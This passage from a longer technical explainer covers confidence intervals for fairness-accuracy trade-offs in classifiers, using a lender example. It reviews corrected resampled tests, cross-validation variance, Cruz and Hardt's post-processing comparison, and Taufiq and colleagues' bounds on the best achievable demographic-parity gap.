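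If the assumption is right, the standard deviation across splits should be √(2/3) times the standard error from a single test set. This gives 2.4 points for the gap when selection rates are near 25%, and 1.0 point for an error rate of 20%. The lender's figures of 2.5 and 1.0 agree well with these values. With many splits, the corrected standard error of the gap approaches 1.7 points, the same as from testing one fixed classifier on 3,000 people.

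Nadeau and Bengio checked the correction on 500 samples of 300 cases each from a large letter-recognition data set, using tests that should reject a true hypothesis 10% of the time. The uncorrected test rejected true hypotheses far more often, at a rate they called "ridiculously high". The corrected test's rejection rate was usually close to 10% or slightly below when they trained on nine tenths of the data. Using more than 15 splits did little to increase the test's power to detect real differences.

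*Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives an example with 50 paired results, where one algorithm scores 0.025 higher than another on average and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.040. With a test set one ninth the size of the training set, the correction raises the p-value from 0.000055 to 0.091, which most journals would call insignificant.

### Comparing two methods

The lender also runs a rival method on the same ten splits and gets a mean error rate of 21.2%, again with a standard deviation of 1.0 point. The corrected intervals are 18.2% to 21.8% for the original method and 19.4% to 23.0% for the rival. They mostly overlap, so a reader who saw them on a chart would probably conclude that the methods can't be told apart.

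That conclusion would be wrong. The lender can subtract one method's error rate from the other's on each split and put an interval around the ten differences. Their mean is 1.2 points. If their standard deviation is 0.6 points, the corrected half-width is 2.26 × 0.6 × √0.6, or 1.05 points. The interval then runs from 0.15 to 2.25 points, so the evidence narrowly favors the original method.

The differences vary so little because a test set with many hard cases raises both methods' error rates, and subtraction removes the shared increase. If the two methods' results were unrelated, the differences would have a standard deviation of 1.4 points and an interval half-width of 2.5 points, and the comparison would be inconclusive. Even then, checking whether the two methods' intervals overlap would be a bad test, because intervals of equal width stop overlapping only when the means are two half-widths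 apart, while a difference of about 1.4 half-widths is already significant.

Besse and colleagues reported that removing sex as a feature from a logistic model trained on the Adult dataset did not significantly change the selection ratio between women and men. The ratio was 0.25 with sex included (interval 0.21 to 0.30) and 0.27 without it (interval 0.23 to 0.31). They may well be right, but if they tested both models on the same people, the separate intervals can't show whether the change is significant, and a paired interval for the change could be much narrower.

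The lender also needs a paired interval for the gap, because a method with a lower error rate isn't necessarily better if its gap is larger. If both methods favor group 0, the lender can also choose a penalty weight λ and calculate error rate + λ × signed gap for both methods on every split. A single paired interval for this sum then shows which method is preferable for a lender with that λ, or that there isn't enough data to tell.

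Comparing four methods in pairs takes six tests, and if each uses the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm can be well above 5%. *Seeing Beyond the Lesion* (2026), which compares models that recognize diseases from tissue images, uses corrected paired tests and then applies Holm's method to six comparisons. Holm's method requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/6, the next smallest below 0.05/5, and so on, stopping at the first one that fails.

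### Where the correction goes wrong

Who is in the training set usually matters, so the assumption behind the correction is at best an approximation. Each person affects the average result through their own test results and through the models they help train. O'Connell and Speiser (2026) show in *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance* that, in large samples, the correction is exact only if these effects combine to give two splits a correlation of n_test/n, where n is the total number of people. Otherwise the interval can be too wide or too narrow.

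If a model minimizes the same smooth loss that the researcher reports, the effect of the training set disappears in large samples and the correction holds. This result doesn't apply to the lender, whose model minimizes a smooth loss such as logistic loss, because the lender reports error rates and gaps instead.

The assumption looks least plausible when the constraint on the gap is tight. Suppose training always brings the gap on the training records exactly to the tolerance. On some splits, chance puts unusually many strong applicants from group 0 in the training set. The constraint compensates for them, so the classifier's gap on new people is below the tolerance. The test set then has unusually few strong applicants from group 0, which lowers the measured gap further. On splits where the training set has unusually few of them, both effects raise the measured gap.

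The measured gaps therefore vary widely from split to split, but the variations cancel in the average. In this extreme case, O'Connell and Speiser's formulas imply a standard deviation across splits of about 3.7 points for the lender, compared with 2.4 from the test sets alone. The corrected interval for the average gap is then much too wide, and the usual one is about right. If training always meets the tolerance exactly, the average gap over many training sets is close to the tolerance, so the lender needs hardly any data to estimate it. The gap of any one classifier still varies around the tolerance, with a standard deviation of about 2.1 points for 2,000 training records.

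The lender's 2.5 points show no sign of such an effect. When the tolerance is tight, it is worth comparing the standard deviation across splits to the value expected from the test sets alone before applying the correction.

### Alternatives to random splits

Ten random splits test some people five or six times and others not at all. Cross-validation avoids this by dividing the data into equal parts, called folds, and using each fold once as the test set. With three folds, the lender still trains on 2,000 people and tests on 1,000 each time, but tests everybody once. O'Connell and Speiser prove that in large samples, under a stability condition, no design with the same training size has a smaller leading variance. If the training set has no effect on the results, ten random splits have 20% more variance than three folds, even though they need more than three times as many training runs.

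Estimating that variance is harder. The standard approach treats the 3,000 test results as independent, which gives a half-width of 1.4 points for the lender's error rate and, with selection rates near 25%, 3.4 points for the gap. The interval for the gap is narrower than the corrected one but still includes zero. The standard approach also leaves out the uncertainty from training, which made up 45% of the leading variance for one measure of prediction error in a simulation by O'Connell and Speiser. They also cite a proof that no unbiased estimate of this variance exists from the test results of a single cross-validation run.

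Repeating cross-validation with new folds and reporting the standard deviation of the averages doesn't solve this. Those averages differ only because of how the lender divided the same 3,000 people, so their spread is almost unrelated to the uncertainty about new people.

Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues compared 13 kinds of interval on 19 data sets, mostly simulated, with 500 repetitions of each problem. The corrected interval and the standard cross-validation interval both passed the initial screening, although nobody has proved that the corrected one has the right coverage. Repeating two-fold cross-validation five times, a popular scheme, did noticeably worse than the other methods that passed. Nested cross-validation, which runs a second cross-validation inside each training set, had very accurate coverage on small data sets but takes a lot of computation. A single test set with a tenth of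 the data was also reliable, but its intervals were much wider. The study measured prediction errors, not parity gaps, so it is only indirect evidence for the horizontal axis of a frontier.

O'Connell and Speiser also describe a 2025 method that repeatedly reweights the people at random and reruns the whole procedure. It includes the uncertainty from training, but keeping its own random error small takes thousands of training runs. That is practical for a logistic regression on 3,000 people, but probably not for a large network at five tolerances.

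### Four different targets

An interval is only useful if it covers the quantity the lender cares about, and a frontier has several candidates.

| Target | Question | Suitable interval |
|---|---|---|
| This classifier | How large is the gap of the classifier the lender will use? | From one test set that played no part in building it |
| The training procedure | What gap does the method give on average with 2,000 records? | From repeated splits, with the correction |
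| One point on the curve | What are the error rate and the gap at this tolerance? | Two intervals that hold together |
| The whole curve | What are they at every tolerance? | Wider intervals that all hold together |

The corrected interval describes the performance of the training procedure rather than of a single trained model. Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues note that the difference between the two is often negligible but can be large for flexible methods such as random forests. The measured error rate is also likely to be slightly too high, because it comes from training on 2,000 people and the lender will probably train the final classifier on all 3,000.

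Confusing the targets can hide discrimination. *Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness* (Rudoler, Asemota and Hooker, 2026) cites a study of audits of fixed insurance-pricing algorithms, in which a variance calculation suited to another target inflated the uncertainty and obscured discrimination. A regulator asking about the classifier a company uses now doesn't need to know how the gap would vary with other training data, but that variation becomes relevant if the company retrains every month.

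Rudoler and colleagues add a target that involves no trained classifier. They take the true probability of a positive label given a person's features and measure the difference between its averages in the two groups. Their interval for this difference accounts for error in estimating the probabilities. It helps assess whether a data source will keep producing unfair models, but it isn't an interval for a point on the frontier.

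Each point on the frontier has two coordinates, the error rate and the gap. If each has a 95% interval, the chance that both intervals contain their true values could be as low as 90%. To guarantee at least 95% for the pair, the lender needs a 97.5% interval for each. With ten splits, this widens the intervals from ±1.8 to ±2.1 percentage points for the error rate and from ±4.4 to ±5.2 for the gap.

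Most published bands are pointwise, so each interval has a 95% chance of covering its own target. Five tolerances and two measures give ten intervals. If these were independent, all ten would cover their targets only about 60% of the time. Because the same people contribute to every point, the true figure is probably higher, but few papers report it. The simplest remedy is to compute each interval at 99.5%. If the standard deviations are the same at every tolerance, the half-widths grow to 2.9 points for the error rate and 7.1 for the gap, wide enough to make many published frontiers look rather uninformative.

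This remedy is cautious because it ignores the similarity between neighboring points. The lender could instead resample the people, rerun the whole procedure each time and record the largest deviation anywhere on the curve. Copies of the same person must then stay on the same side of each split, or the classifier will be tested on records it was trained on. A band that covers the whole curve still applies only to this training method. Intervals for the best curve any classifier could achieve require a different argument.

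### Tests that adapt to small groups

All these intervals rely on counts large enough for a normal approximation, which may fail when a group has only a few dozen people. Ferrara and colleagues therefore count four kinds of people in the test set: selected and refused members of the group, and selected and refused people outside it. If every count is at least 30, they use the normal interval for the signed gap.

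If any count is below 30, they use a Bayesian interval. They start from a flat prior, which adds one imaginary person to each of the four counts, then draw many sets of selection rates consistent with the data and calculate the gap for each. The interval is the middle 95% of those gaps, and they report a violation if it excludes zero.

Suppose a classifier refuses 30% of a large population and 6 of the 10 members of a small group. The interval for the group's refusal rate runs from 31% to 83%, which just excludes 30%, so the test detects a violation. With 5 refusals, the interval would start at 23% and the test would detect no violation. If the classifier refuses half the population, at least 9 of the 10 group members must be refused for the test to detect a violation.

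Ferrara and colleagues start by assuming that the gap is zero and look for evidence against it, which is why very small groups nearly always pass. Besse and colleagues instead start by assuming that the ratio is at or below a limit such as 0.8, and the classifier passes only if the data show that the ratio is higher. The same reasoning works for a tolerance on the gap. The lender's corrected interval for the gap, from −1.4 to 7.4 points, is good evidence that the gap is below 10 points, but it can't show that the gap is below 5.

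### Recent practice

Papers from 2025 and 2026 handle repeated splits in very different ways. Ferrara and colleagues ran 20 tests, one on each split. The results show how stable a verdict is, but they aren't independent evidence, because the splits reuse the same people. Even with a perfectly fair classifier, a test at the 5% level would give a false positive on one split in 20 on average.

Nadeau and Bengio published the journal version of their correction in *Inference for the Generalization Error* (2003), and it is still in regular use. *The Variance Brain Foundation Models Forgot* (2026), a study that predicts cognitive scores from brain scans, reports the usual and corrected p-values side by side, so readers can see how much the correction changes them. It also notes that the corrected test becomes more sensitive only when more people are included, and that the test statistic grows as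 the square root of the number of people.

*Predicting Deep Neural Network Training Outcomes from Early Training Telemetry* (2026) misstates the Nadeau–Bengio correction. It draws ten splits with a quarter of the data for testing, and multiplies the usual standard error by √(1 + n_test/n_train). As printed, this formula replaces 1/K with (1/K) × (1 + n_test/n_train), which is 0.13 for these splits, while Nadeau and Bengio's factor is 0.43. The resulting intervals are little more than half as wide as they should be. With the same formula, the lender's half-width for the gap would be 2.2 points instead of 4.4, and the interval, from 0.8 to 5.2 points, would wrongly exclude parity.

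## One accurate model with adjusted thresholds against a thousand others

Separate thresholds for each group give the exact frontier when the lender knows every applicant's true probability of repaying. Real lenders have only a model's estimates. Many researchers assumed that in that case, changing the data or the training would work better than adjusting the thresholds of a finished model. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, compared 11,000 trained models and found none that clearly beat the most accurate one after its thresholds were adjusted.

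The study's constraint was equalized odds, not demographic parity. It measured violations as the largest difference between any two groups in the true positive rate (for a lender, the share of repayers approved) or the false positive rate (the share of defaulters approved). A classifier can do well on one constraint and badly on the other. In the example with evenly spread repayment probabilities, the thresholds that close the demographic parity gap approve 69.1% of repayers in both groups, but 19.8% of defaulters in group 0 and 28.0% in group 1, an equalized odds violation of 8.2 percentage points. The study's accuracy figures therefore don't indicate how much accuracy a classifier loses under demographic parity, but its way of comparing methods works for both constraints.

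### The design

Cruz and Hardt used five prediction tasks from the American Community Survey, a US census survey, each covering 0.6 to 2.3 million people. They ran each task once with the four largest racial groups and once with only the two largest. An eleventh comparison used MEPS, a survey of medical care with 49,075 records and three groups. They left out COMPAS because of problems in how its data were collected, and German Credit because it is small, old and coded in a way that hides people's sex.

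For each comparison, they trained 1,000 models, 50 with each of 20 training methods, using randomly chosen settings. Four of the methods had no fairness constraint: gradient boosting (which adds up many small decision trees), random forests, neural networks and logistic regression. The rest combined one of these with a fairness method. Two of the fairness methods change the data, one by learning new features that conceal the group and the other by removing the features' correlation with it. Three act during training: the reductions method of Agarwal and colleagues, its grid-search version, and FairGBM, a form of gradient boosting with fairness constraints.

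On the census tasks, 60% of the people were for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing. The procedure had four steps.

1. Train all 1,000 models.
2. On the validation data, remove the effect of any fairness constraint from each model, and pick the model that is then most accurate.
3. Adjust this one model's group thresholds on the validation data, for tolerances one point apart.
4. Measure the adjusted versions and the 1,000 original models on the test data.

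Fairness plays no part in choosing the model.

### Unprocessing

Cruz and Hardt call step 2 "unprocessing". The lender keeps a trained model's scores but sets a new threshold for each group to minimize the error rate, with no limit on the disparity. This shows how accurate the model would have been without the constraint.

An invented example shows why this matters. A researcher compares post-processed logistic regression with boosted trees trained under a demographic parity constraint.

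| Classifier | Error rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, ordinary training | 20.0% | 12 points |
| Logistic regression, post-processed | 21.0% | 2 points |
| Boosted trees, trained under the constraint | 19.0% | 2 points |
| The same trees, unprocessed | 18.0% | 13 points |
| The same trees, unprocessed and then post-processed | 18.9% | 2 points |

The constrained trees do better than the post-processed logistic regression because trees are a better model for these data, not because they were trained under the constraint. At a gap of 2 points, the constrained trees' error rate is 2 points lower, but the unprocessed trees also beat ordinary logistic regression by 2 points. Keeping the gap small raises either model's error rate by about a point. Post-processing the trees' own scores does at least as well as constrained training. This is guaranteed on the data used to set the thresholds,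 because the original thresholds are still among the options.

Many earlier comparisons were also flawed because they required exact equality from post-processing but allowed other methods some disparity. In an example from Cruz and Hardt's conference slides, the unconstrained classifier has an accuracy of 80.1% and a violation of 44 points. Exact equalized odds lowers the accuracy to 77.6%, but a tolerance of 5 points lowers it only to 79.9%. Another method with an accuracy of 78.5% and a violation of 5 points would look better than exact post-processing, although post-processing at the same tolerance is 1.4 points more accurate.

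### Finding the best thresholds for a tolerance

Lowering a group's threshold raises both its true positive rate T and its false positive rate F. The pairs (F, T) for all thresholds form the group's ROC curve. The lender can also reach any point in the curve's convex hull (the smallest convex region containing the curve) by choosing at random between thresholds.

For a tolerance r, the lender picks one point in each group's hull to minimize the error rate

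Σ πₛ × [(1 − bₛ) × Fₛ + bₛ × (1 − Tₛ)],

where πₛ is the group's share of the population and bₛ its base rate. For every pair of groups, the two values of F may differ by at most r, and so may the two values of T. The error rate and the limits are linear in F and T, so this is a linear program, a kind of problem that standard software solves in seconds even for these data sets.

With r = 0, all groups must share a single point that lies in every hull. The group with the lowest curve limits how good that point can be, and the lender may have to randomize decisions in the other groups to bring them down to it. A small tolerance can make this randomization unnecessary. In one example that Cruz and Hardt plot, a tolerance of 5 points puts every group back on the edge of its own hull.

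To apply demographic parity, the lender only needs to change the limits. A group's selection rate, bₛTₛ + (1 − bₛ)Fₛ, is also linear in Tₛ and Fₛ, so the lender limits the differences between these rates instead. The researchers' software package, error-parity, now offers demographic parity with a chosen tolerance.

### The result

In all eleven comparisons, the post-processed model matched or beat every other model at every level of violation, within the 95% intervals. The table shows the model that resulted from step 2 in each comparison with four groups.

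| Task | People | Most accurate model after unprocessing | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 1.6 million | Boosting, no fairness method | 82.1% |
| Public health coverage | 1.1 million | Boosting, no fairness method | 80.8% |
| Travel time to work | 1.4 million | Boosting, correlation removed | 71.3% |
| Change of address | 0.6 million | Boosting, grid search | 77.0% |
| Employment | 2.3 million | Boosting, correlation removed | 83.1% |

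On the income task with four groups, the chosen model had a violation of 38 points, and adjusting its thresholds traced the whole frontier from there down to zero. With two groups, the violation at the highest accuracy was only 16 points. On the change of address and employment tasks, it was below 1 point with two groups, so those two comparisons barely test a fairness method.

In three of the five rows, a model trained with a fairness method scored best. This is slightly at odds with Cruz and Hardt's advice to start from the best unconstrained model, but it isn't good evidence that fairness methods improve the scores, because five of the six kinds of boosted model in the study used a fairness method. If all six kinds were equally good, one of those five would come first five times out of six by chance.

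The intervals come from resampling the people in the evaluation data. The income task has about 320,000 test cases, so the choice of test cases changes accuracy by only about ±0.13 points, and "matched" is a strong claim there. MEPS has 15,675 test cases and an interval of about ±0.5 points, and Cruz and Hardt note that its intervals were the widest. The intervals don't include the effect of training on different people, which is probably small with a million records but could matter with a few thousand.

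The design favors the other models in one respect. The researchers chose the post-processed model using validation data, while the charts show test results for all 1,000 models, including any that did well on the test set by chance. Even so, none was clearly above the post-processed frontier.

Post-processing also required much less computation. On the income task, the reductions method took about ten times as long to train as ordinary boosting, and each run produced one classifier.

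### What this implies for demographic parity

Cruz and Hardt did not draw the same frontiers for demographic parity, so the case there rests mainly on theory. Suppose the lender applies the optimal thresholds for some penalty weight λ to estimated probabilities η̂ instead of the true ones. A decision changes only if η̂ and η fall on opposite sides of the applicant's threshold t, which means that η is closer to t than to η̂. The wrong decision adds 2|η − t| to the penalized sum, error rate + λ × signed gap. Averaged over all applicants,

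penalized sum ≤ lowest possible sum + 2 × average of |η̂ − η|.

If the probability estimates are off by 1 percentage point on average, the sum is at most 2 percentage points above its minimum. The actual loss is usually much smaller, because most people are far enough from the threshold to get the same decision either way. So a model with accurate probabilities is close to the frontier after post-processing, and no fairness method can improve on it by much. Boosted trees trained on large tables are probably accurate enough for this to hold.

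The most accurate model without a constraint can still be a poor choice under one. Suppose a model ranks applicants very well around a 50% chance of repaying, but gives everyone between 60% and 80% the same score. If parity pushes a group's threshold to 70%, the lender can only pick at random within that band, and a slightly less accurate model that ranks those people properly may make fewer errors. Researchers have constructed similar cases for equalized odds, where post-processing the best unconstrained model is not optimal. Cruz and Hardt found none in their data, but suggest that smaller data sets could be more prone to them. A cautious lender can post-process several accurate models and compare them on validation data at the tolerance it intends to use.

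Zhang and colleagues prove that a training-time method and a post-processing method both approach the optimal frontier as the data grow and the errors in training and estimation shrink. They also applied the two methods in sequence, for equalized odds on two tabular data sets. The combination usually performed between the two methods used alone, so combining them gained little.

The lender still needs enough data to set the thresholds. Cruz and Hardt had about 320,000 validation records for the income task. With 1,000 records, a lender can bring the gap to zero on the validation data and still expect a gap of 2 or 3 points on new applicants. *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* (2025) includes a hypothetical post-processor that sets its thresholds on the test data. Comparing it with a real post-processor shows how much accuracy and fairness are lost when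 thresholds tuned on one set of data are applied to another.

### Objections to group thresholds

The most serious practical objection to adjusting thresholds is that the lender must know each applicant's group when it makes the decision. A lender without this information can use estimates of group membership, but may lose much more accuracy. Cruz and Hardt's results don't show which method such a lender should use, because their post-processing always had access to race. Zhang and colleagues tested methods that don't use the group to decide, but didn't compare training-time methods with post-processing. Training under the constraint therefore remains a serious option for such a lender.

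Even a lender that knows an applicant's group may not be allowed to use it, since separate thresholds openly hold people to different standards. Lipton and colleagues object that constrained training can treat the groups differently too. That is a good reply to anyone who thinks such training is morally better than separate thresholds, but it is less useful to a lender whose lawyers accept the use of group data in training but not in decisions.

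Randomization is a smaller problem for demographic parity than for equalized odds. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) notes that demographic parity needs no random decisions when scores are continuous, whereas constraints that combine two parity conditions need some. Standard software may randomize anyway. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) reports that identical runs of ThresholdOptimizer, the post-processing tool in Fairlearn, gave different predictions until its random seed was fixed. Fixing the seed makes the experiment repeatable, but some applicants' results still depend on a random draw.

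It is also unclear how well the result extends beyond tabular data. Cruz and Hardt did not test images or text, where a model's predicted probabilities may be less accurate. *OxonFair* (2024), a fairness toolkit paper, cites a benchmark on medical images in which the best training-time methods did not significantly improve on ordinary training. This weakens the case for those methods on images, but doesn't show that adjusted thresholds would do better.

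### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Later results mostly support post-processing, though their conclusions are less sweeping. *General Post-Processing Framework for Fairness Adjustment of Machine Learning Models* (2025) adds a learned correction to an existing model's predictions without changing the model itself. On Adult, German Credit and COMPAS, its trade-off between fairness and accuracy was nearly identical to that of training against an adversary, the approach in Zhao and Gordon's experiment.

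Angelozzi and Arcolezi (2026), in *Where to Intervene?*, compared eight fairness methods on models trained with differentially private synthetic data, which is generated in a way that limits the influence of any one real person's record. The better of two post-processing methods beat the best training-time method in 79.2% of paired comparisons and beat the best pre-processing method in 72.8%. Post-processing had an advantage because it was tuned on real data, but the conclusion held when the researchers repeated the test with private tuning data.

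The win rates depend on how the researchers scored the methods. They combined utility U (accuracy or a related measure) and the disparity m into a distance from perfection, √(0.5 × (1 − U)² + 0.5 × m²). At an accuracy of 80%, removing a 10-point disparity offsets a loss of 2.4 points of accuracy. A lender with other priorities might rank the methods differently, and comparing them at equal disparity would avoid this problem. The 11,088 pairs also reuse four data sets, so they provide much less evidence than as many independent comparisons would.

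Narla applied ThresholdOptimizer, a post-processing method, under demographic parity to 21 combinations of a model and a data set. The initial gap was above 20 points in 14 of them, and it shrank in only nine of those. Four of the five failures came from tiny groups. The measured gap was the difference between the most and least favored groups, whatever their size, and one test set had seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant. When only groups with at least 30 test records are counted, the gap shrank in all four.

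The fifth failure was a random forest that predicted students' results. It had fit its training records perfectly, and the tool had set the thresholds on those same records, so the thresholds worked badly on new students. The gap rose from 23.5 to 36.3 points. With thresholds set on held-out records, it fell to 0.7 points. A random forest on MEPS showed the same pattern. Cruz and Hardt avoided this problem by setting their thresholds on validation data.

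Narla also found that post-processing widened the gap in three of the four cases where it began below 5 points, and recommends checking the initial gap before applying a constraint. The check is sensible, but these cases are weak evidence that the constraint widened the gap. ThresholdOptimizer was set to maximize balanced accuracy, which gives the two classes equal weight, while the original models used the default threshold. For boosted trees on agricultural loans, the share of borrowers predicted to default rose from about 2% to between 16% and 19%, and the gap rose from 0.9 to 3.1 points. When a model selects almost nobody, the gap is small however it chooses them. Partnerships were originally only 0.65 times as likely as corporations to be predicted to default, which is not close to parity. The higher selection rates by themselves also more than double the gap's sampling error.

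The switch to balanced accuracy as the objective also distorts the accuracy figures. On law school data, post-processing cut the gap by 96% to 97% for all three models, but accuracy fell by 15.9 points for boosted trees, 14.8 for logistic regression and 1.0 for the random forest. Narla points out that these losses include the effect of the switch, and that separating it from the effect of the constraint would require a baseline with the new objective and no constraint.

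## Confidence intervals for the best achievable curve from a single model

Cruz and Hardt showed that none of their 11,000 models clearly beat a post-processed one, but somebody could still train a better model. In *Achievable Fairness on Your Data With Utility Guarantees*, Taufiq, Ton and Liu (2024) try to cover the models nobody has trained. They fix a kind of model, such as logistic regression or a particular neural network, and bound the smallest demographic parity gap that any model of that kind can have at each level of accuracy. Intervals from repeated splits instead describe a training method's average performance, which may be far from the best possible.

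Let G(ψ) be the smallest gap among all models of the chosen kind with an accuracy of at least ψ, with both gap and accuracy measured over the whole population. G never falls as ψ rises, because a stricter accuracy requirement leaves fewer models to choose from. G describes the frontier by giving the smallest gap for each accuracy instead of the lowest error for each gap. The definition doesn't include classifiers that choose between models at random, and these can sometimes have a smaller gap than G(ψ) at the same accuracy.

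Taufiq and colleagues show how trade-off curves can mislead without confidence intervals. They trained one model on COMPAS, randomly split 2,000 held-out cases in half, and drew the model's trade-off curve on each half. Between 62% and 66% accuracy, one curve had clearly larger gaps than the other. The curves differed only because the test cases did, but if they had come from two different methods, a reader would have called one method worse.

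### One network for every penalty weight

A lender needs models for many penalty weights to draw a whole curve, and training forty large networks takes a lot of computation. In *You Only Train Once*, Dosovitskiy and Djolonga train a single network that takes its loss weights as an extra input. They developed the idea for tasks such as image compression. *Optimizing Multiple Loss Functions with Loss-Conditional Training* (Dosovitskiy, 2020) describes a compression model that lets users choose between smaller files and sharper pictures without switching models.

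Taufiq and colleagues apply this to fairness. For a fixed penalty weight λ, their loss for demographic parity is

average cross-entropy + λ × |average of σ(score) in group 1 − average of σ(score) in group 0|.

Cross-entropy is the smooth loss used in logistic regression. The function σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)) is an S-shaped proxy for selection, of the kind Yao and colleagues suggest.

For each batch of training records, the program draws a new λ between 0.000001 and 10, feeds it to the network and uses the same λ in the loss. Every factor of ten in that range is equally likely, so about five batches in seven have a λ below 0.1 and almost no fairness penalty. After training, the lender changes only the λ given to the network. A λ near zero should give a classifier close to the most accurate one, a λ of 10 should give one with a small gap, and the values in between trace the curve.

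Small side networks turn λ into a multiplier m(λ) and a shift c(λ), which change values inside the main network:

new value = m(λ) × old value + c(λ).

Dosovitskiy and Djolonga proved that one network can do as well as separately trained ones if it is large enough. Taufiq and colleagues concede that this condition is hard to check. On Adult and COMPAS, their own description suggests that it fails. There the main model is a logistic regression with a score s(x), and λ changes only that final score. The lender approves when m(λ) × s(x) + c(λ) is above zero, which for a positive multiplier means

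s(x) > −c(λ)/m(λ).

Every classifier on the curve then ranks applicants in the same order, and changing λ only moves the threshold they all share. In the example with evenly spread repayment probabilities, moving a shared threshold was a very inefficient way to close the gap. Separately trained logistic regressions have more freedom, because each can give less weight to features that reveal the group.

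### How far the measurements can be off

The limits use calibration data, which the lender keeps out of training. For accuracy, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that with probability at least 1 − α, the measured value on n cases lies within

δ = √(ln(2/α)/(2n))

of the true one. With 1,000 cases and 95% confidence, this is √(3.69/2,000), or 0.043. The lender's candidate Q, with a measured accuracy of 84%, therefore has a true accuracy between 79.7% and 88.3%. The usual normal interval is only about half as wide, at ±2.3 points, but it relies on an approximation. Hoeffding's holds for any sample size and any accuracy.

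An interval for the gap is harder to calculate because the gap compares two groups of different sizes. One option is to put an interval around each group's selection rate and combine the two. The other is to pair each of the 300 people in the smaller group with a random member of the larger one and average the differences in their decisions, which leaves 400 people unused. Taufiq and colleagues suggest that pairing may give narrower intervals. For the lender, pairing does so with Bernstein's inequality, which accounts for how much the individual results vary, but not with Hoeffding's.

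Q has a measured gap of 10 points, with selection rates of 75% and 65%. The table uses the narrower option for each inequality, and each bound holds with 97.5% confidence. The Bernstein row treats the measured variances as exact.

| Method | Q's accuracy is at least | Q's gap is at most |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 79.7% | 24.1 points |
| Bernstein | 80.7% | 21.0 points |
| Normal approximation | 81.7% | 16.3 points |

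### The upper limit

Both bounds in a row are correct with at least 95% probability. If they are correct, Q itself is a model with an accuracy of at least 81.7% and a gap of at most 16.3 points (using the last row). The smallest gap available at an accuracy of 81.7% therefore can't be more than 16.3 points. In general, if L is a lower bound on a model's accuracy and U an upper bound on its gap,

G(L) ≤ U.

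The limit is correct even if Q is a poor model. If the lender stopped training too early, or λ controls the network badly, the limit will be higher than necessary. It also applies at any lower accuracy, because G is no larger there. A lender who needs 80% accuracy can therefore use any model whose lower bound on accuracy is above 80%.

Like the guarantees for most published bands, this one covers one point on the curve at a time, here with λ chosen in advance. For the intervals at fifty values of λ to hold simultaneously, the lender has to divide the 5% error probability among them. Hoeffding's margin for accuracy then grows from 4.3 to 6.2 percentage points, which seems reasonable for a whole curve.

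### The lower limit and the unknown distance

The same reasoning doesn't work in the other direction. If the lender is confident that Q's gap is at least 3.7 points, some other model could still have the same accuracy and no gap at all. A lower limit on G has to allow for how far Q is from the best model of its kind. Taufiq and colleagues call this distance Δ:

Δ = Q's gap − G(Q's accuracy).

Suppose Q's gap is at least L′ and its accuracy is at most U′. The smallest gap at Q's own accuracy equals Q's gap minus Δ, so it is at least L′ − Δ. Since G doesn't fall as accuracy rises,

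G(U′) ≥ L′ − Δ.

With the normal approximation, U′ is 86.3% and L′ is 3.7 points. If Q is the best possible model at its accuracy, Δ is zero, and no model with an accuracy of 86.3% has a gap below 3.7 points. But if a better model could match Q's accuracy with a gap of 6 points instead of 10, Δ is 4 points and the lower limit is below zero, so it doesn't rule out any gap.

Δ is unknown, so Taufiq and colleagues guess it by training a few extra models in the ordinary way, each with one randomly chosen penalty weight, and comparing them with the single network's curve on the calibration data. If some of these models have smaller gaps at the same accuracy, the largest difference becomes the guess for Δ, and the whole lower limit moves down by that amount. Otherwise, the limit stays where it is.

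On Adult, a quarter of the separately trained models for demographic parity fell below the unadjusted lower limit of the bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the calibration data. Adjusting the limit with just two extra models reduced that share to zero. Only two of the twelve curves in the main experiment needed a shift, both on Adult. The single common threshold is a plausible reason.

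Two extra models can show that the network is not optimal, but they can't confirm that it is, because they use the same smooth loss and may have the same errors. Two random weights may also miss the part of the curve where the network does worst. Taufiq and colleagues prove that Δ shrinks as the training data grow, at a rate of 1/√n at best. But the theorem assumes that training finds the model with the smallest measured gap at the required accuracy, whereas the network is trained to minimize a smooth loss. The 95% confidence level of the lower limit therefore depends on a guess, unlike that of the upper limit.

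One of the paper's tables is inconsistent with the procedure. For equalized odds on COMPAS, it shows 80% of the separately trained models below the lower limit, whether the adjustment uses zero, two or five extra models. If that many models were really below the limit, five random ones would almost certainly include at least one of them, and the limit would have moved. The 80% may be a mistake, since another table, which uses Bernstein intervals, shows only 10% for the same case.

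### Reading the three regions

Taufiq and colleagues plot accuracy on the horizontal axis and the gap on the vertical axis, so the curve rises to the right. The two limits divide the chart into three regions.

A classifier above the upper limit is probably suboptimal, meaning that another model of the same kind is at least as accurate and has a smaller gap. In the COMPAS example, both curves stayed between the limits, while the curve of a model whose training stopped after 20 passes through the data was above them. Detecting suboptimal classifiers is the best use of the method because the upper limit requires no assumption about Δ.

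The label "permissible" for the region between the limits is misleading. A classifier there may have a large gap, break the law, or fall well short of the best model. Its position means only that the calibration data don't show it to be suboptimal. With few calibration cases, the region is wide and includes almost every classifier.

A classifier below the lower limit is labeled "unlikely". If one turns up there, the guess for Δ was probably too small. A company might cite the lower limit in its defense, arguing that no model as accurate as its own could have a smaller gap. That argument depends on the guess for Δ, so a regulator should ask what else the company tried.

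The guarantee holds over repeated draws of the calibration data, with the trained network held fixed. It also applies only to the chosen kind of model, so a larger network, or one with more features, could fall below the lower limit without contradicting the guarantee. Liu and Molinari (2024), in *Inference for an Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, instead estimate a theoretical frontier that isn't tied to one kind of model.

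### What the experiment found

Taufiq and colleagues tested the method on four data sets. They used a tenth of each for calibration and trained two extra models to estimate Δ. The last column gives the half-width of the 95% Hoeffding confidence interval for accuracy, calculated from the size of the calibration set.

| Data set | Size | Prediction | Groups | Calibration cases | Half-width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
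| Adult | 48,842 | Income above $50,000 | Men and women | 4,884 | 1.9 points |
| COMPAS | 6,172 | Reoffending | African American defendants and all others | 617 | 5.5 points |
| CelebA | 202,599 | Smiling in a photograph | Men and women | 20,260 | 1.0 point |
| Jigsaw | 107,106 | Toxic online comment | Comments about men and about women | 10,711 | 1.3 points |

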